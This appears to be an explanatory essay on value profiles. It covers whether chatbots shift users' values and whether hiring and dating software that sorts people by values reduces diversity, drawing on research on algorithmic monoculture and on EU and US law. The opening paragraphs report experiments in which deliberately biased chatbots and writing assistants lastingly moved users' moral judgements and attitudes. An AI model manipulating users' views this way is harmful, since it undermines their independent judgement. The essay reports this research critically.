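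Some effects of chatbots last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute conversations changed people's moral judgements for two weeks. The chatbots were instructed to do this, and neutral conversations had no effect. Rahman and colleagues also describe research by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which writing assistants that favoured one side of a debate moved users' attitudes towards that side. Warnings did not prevent this, and the assistants had more effect than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

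Both experiments measured judgements and attitudes on particular questions, which can change while a person's broader values stay the same. Both also used chatbots that researchers had deliberately biased. The results show that a company might lastingly shift its users' views in one direction if it tried to, but the evidence that ordinary conversations have lasting effects is much weaker. Repeated conversations over months could have effects that a single half-hour session cannot reveal.

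### From general chatbots to personal value models

The optimists propose giving a chatbot information about each user's values. The study of rewritten comments suggests that a little information is not enough. GPT-4 had information that a writer opposed same-sex marriage, but it still often removed that opposition from her comment. A detailed profile might work better, but only if the request for a constructive tone did not override it. Marta would need a system that preserved her attachment to tradition when it rewrote her letter.

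Rewriting also makes it harder to infer a person's values from her text. Software that read only Marta's polished letters might give her a high score for universalism because of what the chatbot added. If her neighbours used the same chatbot, their inferred profiles would look more alike even if nobody's values had changed. The software would need to use messages people wrote themselves, or ask them about their values directly.

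Rahman and colleagues point out that a values questionnaire given right after a conversation may partly measure what the conversation brought to mind. Marta might appear more ambitious than usual if an app measured her values just after she discussed a job offer. Measuring them before the conversation, or again some days later, would help separate a passing effect from her lasting priorities.

A chatbot that used profiles could also influence people differently from the chatbots in these studies. It might encourage Marta's love of tradition and her neighbour's love of novelty, so that their values moved apart or stayed as they were. If its makers gave it a target profile instead, it could pull both of them towards the same values, using their profiles to measure how far each was from the target.

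## Whether selecting people by their values removes values or only sorts them

If a bus company rejects Marta because she values tradition, she still values it. She may find work at a cathedral instead, in which case the company's drivers become more alike but the town's values stay as diverse as before. Value profiles would make such selection easy, because an employer or dating service could compare thousands of people at once. Whether the town loses diversity depends on what rejected people do next and whether other employers reject them too.

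### Why sorting leaves the total unchanged

When a population is divided into groups, such as workplaces, its variance has two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

The variance within groups is the average of the groups' variances, and the variance between groups is the variance of the groups' averages. Larger groups count for more in both.

Suppose half of a town scores +1 for tradition and half scores −1, and everyone works for one of two firms.

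| Situation | Within firms | Between firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm employs both kinds of people equally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One firm employs only the +1s, the other only the −1s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After sorting, half of the +1s become −1s and change firms | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Perfect sorting makes each firm uniform but leaves the town's variance at 1. That variance falls only when people's values change, as in the last row, or when the next generation holds different values. If people with a value of +1 pretended to be −1 to get better jobs, the values people express would become less diverse, but the values they hold would not change.

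Sorting can even protect diversity if people conform to their colleagues. Suppose everyone moves halfway towards the average of their own firm. In the mixed firms that average is 0, so the town loses three quarters of its variance. In the sorted firms everyone is already at the average, so no one moves. But people in sorted firms rarely work with anyone unlike themselves. Mill wanted varied ways of life partly so that others could learn from them, which is harder when people who differ rarely meet.

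### How firms come to employ similar people

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider describes a process he calls attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who fit badly tend to leave. Schneider predicts that an organisation's staff will become more alike, and warns that it might struggle to adapt as a result. He traces an organisation's character to its founder's goals, so his theory also implies that organisations with different founders will differ from each other.

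Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) tested the prediction in *Personality and Organizations*, using questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation had more similar personalities than chance would explain, but with so many managers, even weak sorting would be statistically significant. A simple calculation from the sample size shows that if managers had joined organisations at random, about 1 per cent of the variance would fall between organisations. Even if the actual share were several times larger, nearly all the variety would remain within each organisation.

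The questionnaire measured personality, not values. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) examined both in 32 organisations and again found that colleagues resembled each other. Both studies are direct evidence of sorting, but neither followed the people these organisations rejected or lost, so they don't show whether society as a whole became less varied.

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion in job interviews. By fit they mostly meant similarity in leisure interests, background and manner. Some firms wanted sporty recruits and others bookish ones, which would sort applicants among firms. But many of the interests that impressed interviewers were expensive,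 so an applicant from a poor family could be a bad fit at every firm. Leisure interests are not values, so the study is only an analogy, but it shows that employers can differ in one criterion while sharing another.

### Screening applicants with games

No known study has followed what happens when employers select applicants by their Schwartz profiles. The closest large study of hiring software in use is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022.

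Applicants played up to 16 online games designed to measure traits such as trust, altruism, planning and risk-taking. Altruism and risk-taking resemble the values of benevolence and stimulation, but the games measured behaviour and did not ask people what they considered important. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of randomly chosen people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played more like the employees. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

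This is Schneider's selection stage carried out by software, since each employer receives more people like those it already has. It should sort people rather than remove any kind, as long as employers start with different staff. When the researchers had pymetrics assess 939 applicants with 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52 models. Even the least favoured applicant would therefore have had jobs open to her, if she had known where to apply and been able to take the job.

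Figures for the whole market can hide such sorting. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but recommends equal shares of each sex overall. In the pymetrics records, overall recommendation rates for different racial groups were close enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination. The rates for individual positions often failed it, and about a quarter of applications from black applicants went to positions whose models failed it for black applicants. An auditor looking for effects on traditional people would also have to check each position separately.

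### Matching partners by their values

Dating services have compared people's answers for years. OkCupid asks its users questions, which answers they would accept from a partner, and how much each question matters to them. It then works out how well each person satisfies the other and takes the geometric mean. If Marta satisfies 90 per cent of a man's weighted requirements and he satisfies 40 per cent of hers, their match is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 60 per cent. (OkCupid also subtracts a margin of error when two people have answered few of the same questions.)

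Each user decides which answers she wants in a match, so there is no single ranking of users by their answers. Someone whom most people reject because she values tradition may be the best match for another traditionalist, and a large service makes it easier for them to find each other.

The match score itself also affects what people do. In the post *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014), OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder reports that the site told some pairs with a 30 per cent match that they were a 90 per cent match. The chance that a first message led to a conversation rose from about 10 to 17 per cent. People may therefore select partners by a score even when it is inaccurate.

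Such scores may not predict attraction well. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel gave speed-daters questionnaires covering more than 100 traits and preferences. A machine-learning program could partly predict who would be popular and who would be keen on others, but not which two people would particularly like each other. Partners do resemble each other in some ways, however. In *Evidence of correlations between human partners* (2023), Horwitz, Balbona and colleagues combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values, compared with 0.08 for extraversion.

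Pairing people with similar values can raise diversity in the next generation. Suppose children's values are the average of their parents', plus individual variation with variance s². If V is the parents' variance and r the correlation between partners, the children's variance is

V′ = V(1 + r) ÷ 2 + s²

When partners pair at random, r is 0, and averaging removes half of the parents' variance before the children add their own. With an r of 0.58, it removes only 21 per cent. Over many generations the variance settles at 2s² ÷ (1 − r), which is about 2.4 times as large with an r of 0.58 as with random pairing. Children also take their values from many sources besides their parents, so the true effect would be smaller. But the calculation does not support the fear that matching partners by their values will make a society uniform. A more likely drawback is that fewer children will grow up with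 parents whose outlooks differ.

### When employers share one ranking

Employers could all buy the same ranking of applicants instead of hiring people like their current staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Any given applicant would be equally valuable to both firms. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use software that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

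In an invented example, Marta is worth 3 points to any employer, Omar 2 and Lena 1. A ranking either has them in that order or mistakenly puts Marta last. Human managers make this mistake 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and the software makes it 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses software | Other firm uses its manager |
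|---|---|---|
| Firm uses software | 2.40 | 2.57 |
| Firm uses its manager | 2.37 | 2.41 |

Each firm does better with the software whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and average 2.40. They would have averaged 2.41 if both had relied on their managers. Marta is shut out of both firms 10 per cent of the time when they share the software, because a single mistake excludes her from both, but only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) when two managers would each have to overlook her.

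Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top applicant must still be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

The loss in the example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that it has a limit. If each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources, however many firms there are. This is because, if competitors have already hired many of the people a firm would have hired in the best outcome, those people's value still counts towards the total. If many of them are still available, the firm could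 get a good recruit by changing its source of advice, so it would not settle for a much worse one.

That guarantee requires every source to be more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as sources become systematically biased, and with enough bias the loss can be arbitrarily large. Software that usually ranked traditional drivers below worse drivers would not meet the requirement.

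Both papers measure the quality of the people hired, not the variety of their values. They also assume that one ranking of applicants is correct for every firm, although different jobs may call for different values. The models are relevant to value profiles mainly because they show that a firm can have good reasons to adopt the same software as its rivals, even when it would be better for all of them to judge applicants separately.

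### Rejected by every employer

For Marta, the danger is that every employer rejects her. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation, and measure it as

H = share of people rejected by everyone ÷ share expected if rejections were independent

If three employers each independently reject 40 per cent of applicants, 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) will fail at all three. If 16 per cent actually do, H is 16 ÷ 6.4, or 2.5. An H of 1 means the employers' decisions overlap no more than they would by chance.

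In tests on three standard datasets, models that shared training data failed the same people more often. Building models for different tasks on one large pretrained model had mixed effects on this overlap, depending on how developers adapted it.

In the pymetrics records, the same people tended to be rejected for different positions. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If 41.8 per cent of applicants had been rejected independently for each position, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for differences in rejection rates between positions, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was still significantly higher than chance would predict. This is partly because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so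 different employers used the same results, and partly because 42 models served more than one company.

The researchers simulated people applying for more jobs, limited to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. An applicant had to try 25 models to bring the risk of failing them all below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Most people in the records submitted only one application to a pymetrics client, and they could also apply to employers who used other methods. The records don't show how many of the people who failed every model they tried were still out of work a year later.

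Employers can increasingly ask a general language model to judge applicants. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the instructions changed even a single model's predictions. This is evidence against applicants being rejected by every employer, but only where employers choose different models and write their own instructions.

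### How much agreement is too much

Two employers may reject the same person because they use similar software, or because both need a driver and she can't drive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that measurements of monoculture depend heavily on how the analyst accounts for shared reasons such as needing a driver.

Suppose two language models answer 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right and 10 per cent of the hard ones, so each is right half the time. Even if they make their mistakes independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because both do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones. An analyst who considered only their overall accuracy would expect 50 per cent.

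Earlier work had found that language models agreed with each other much more than expected from their accuracy. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 exam questions, and of 451 models to a harder set. Once they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected.

That doesn't prove that the models were independent. An analyst has to estimate the questions' difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues found hardly any excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, and it appeared only as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

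The pymetrics result has this weakness because its baseline accounts for how selective each position was but not for differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so some of the people who failed everywhere may have been weak candidates for every job they tried. The researchers compare their result with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections overlapped no more than chance would predict. But that experiment's designers deliberately made the applications equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to reject the same people. A better comparison would follow real applicants to employers who don't share a vendor.

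For values, choosing the baseline is partly a moral decision. If every employer in town marks Marta down for her love of tradition, an analyst could record her as a "hard-to-place" applicant and conclude that the employers decided independently. That baseline would hide the effect the pessimists fear. A useful measure would adjust for skills the job requires, such as driving, but not for values it doesn't require.

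### A defence of algorithmic monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that shared algorithms are less harmful than most writers on the subject assume. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model. To test an extreme case, Hedden and Raghavan suppose that software alone makes every hiring decision.

A shared algorithm doesn't necessarily exclude more people than separate rankings do. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a ranking. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere takes its next choice, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. Separate rankings can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets nothing, although both firms consider her second best. If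 both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they will again hire A and C and leave B without a job.

A shared algorithm may still exclude different people than separate algorithms would. Hedden and Raghavan show that if nothing is known about the rankings, any group is equally likely to end up jobless under either system. They accept that this changes if every available algorithm puts some group or other at the bottom. A shared algorithm would then be certain to shut one group out, while separate ones might not. A target profile for hiring has a similar effect because it ranks the people furthest from it last. If the town's employers share a target low on tradition, the ten jobless people will be those who value tradition most. If the employers have different targets, the jobless are more likely to vary in their values. The number of jobless people is the same either way, but a shared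 target puts much more pressure on one kind of person to change.

Some critics say that every applicant should have at least some chance of getting the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that fairness may not require this, because applicants are not equally qualified. Even if chances should match merit, giving someone no chance can come closer to that ideal than giving everyone an equal chance. If two applicants deserve chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the stronger one the job outright is closer to those figures than tossing a coin. This reply works less well for values that have no bearing on the job. If Marta drives as well as her rival, she has an equal claim to the job. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that people with equal claims should have equal chances.

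Another worry is that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any good algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that when the bottom of a shared ranking changes, different people are left jobless. But a ranking by values would change slowly, because most adults' values change slowly, and a new qualification takes much less time to acquire than a new set of values. Someone far from the target this year would probably still be far from it in ten years.

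She could also pretend to have the values being selected for. If every firm uses the same test, every applicant has a reason to learn how to pass it, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that a simple shared algorithm might be easy to game. They propose combining many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, so that a trick that works on one of them gains little. They add that separate algorithms also give applicants a reason to game them, since it may be worthwhile to study one firm's test and ignore the rest. Pretending to have different values would probably be easier on a questionnaire than in a game whose scoring the player doesn't know.

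They also propose combining algorithms to answer the objection that many judges have more information than one. They simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 applicants whose true quality employers could only estimate. A shared ranking based on one estimate per applicant did worst, separate rankings did better, and a shared ranking based on the average of all the separate estimates did best. They doubt this is always practical, because someone would first have to pay for all the separate estimates. They also point out that human managers often make the same mistakes as each other, such as overrating attractive applicants, so managers' decisions may be less independent than they seem, even without shared software.

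Averaging scores improves a ranking only if there is one right answer. Suppose a monastery wants people who score +1 on tradition and an advertising agency wants people who score −1, and each marks applicants down by the square of their distance from its target. The average of the two marks is highest for people at 0, who suit neither employer. An averaged ranking would therefore remove the disagreement between employers that lets different people find different jobs.

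Hedden and Raghavan consider the last objection perhaps the strongest. An algorithm that always picks the applicant who looks best today learns nothing about the others. If a bus company never hires traditional drivers, it cannot find out that they are good at the job. In simulations where employers learned from the performance of everyone hired, firms that started with separate information made better choices overall than firms that shared a single set, because they tried more kinds of people. Pooling all the separate information led to even better choices. Employers can also use algorithms designed to favour applicants whose ability is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite Li and colleagues (2026), who used hiring data from a large American company and found that such an algorithm selected a more demographically varied group than algorithms that took the highest-rated applicants.

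Much of this defence depends on the fact that a person can hold only one job, whereas there is no such limit on how much attention one person can receive. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor if every jury used the same ranking, although juries would have a commercial reason to differ. A platform that ranks posts or profiles can likewise show everyone the same top results. A shared ranking could therefore exclude more people from public attention than from work, even though losing a job usually hurts more than losing attention.

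### What the law restricts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the use of some value profiles. It forbids organisations from processing data that reveal a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation. Software that inferred Marta's religion from her messages would therefore fall under the rule even if she had never mentioned her faith.

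It is less clear whether a value score counts as revealing a religious or philosophical belief. One PVQ-RR item on tradition mentions the customs of a religion, but a score for novelty may reveal no philosophical belief. Where the rule applies, an employer could not easily rely on consent, because the European data-protection authorities doubt that people can freely refuse someone who controls their job.

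The regulation also gives people a general right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. It gives recruitment without human involvement as an example. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, the rule might still apply to a vendor that scored applicants' values, even if a manager gave the final approval.

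The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or their known or inferred personal characteristics, when the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A landlord who rejected Marta because of a score built from months of her chats with a companion app might well violate the ban. A bus company that used applicants' answers to a questionnaire about their values only to choose drivers probably would not.

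The Act treats software for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk and imposes duties such as managing risks, keeping records and having humans oversee the system. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will regulate how employers use such software but will not forbid employers to prefer some values to others.

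American federal law forbids employers to discriminate by religion, race or sex, but not by values as such. A hiring screen that gave lower scores to applicants who value tradition might reject members of some religions more often, which could lead to a discrimination claim. But Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order has cast doubt on claims based on unequal effects rather than intent. A secular traditionalist would have no such claim even without the order. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but employers have some discretion over whether the law covers them, and research has found that its effect is limited.

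Even under these rules, every employer in a town could use the same lawful target profile. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same software. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman go further and suggest making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring in a sector.
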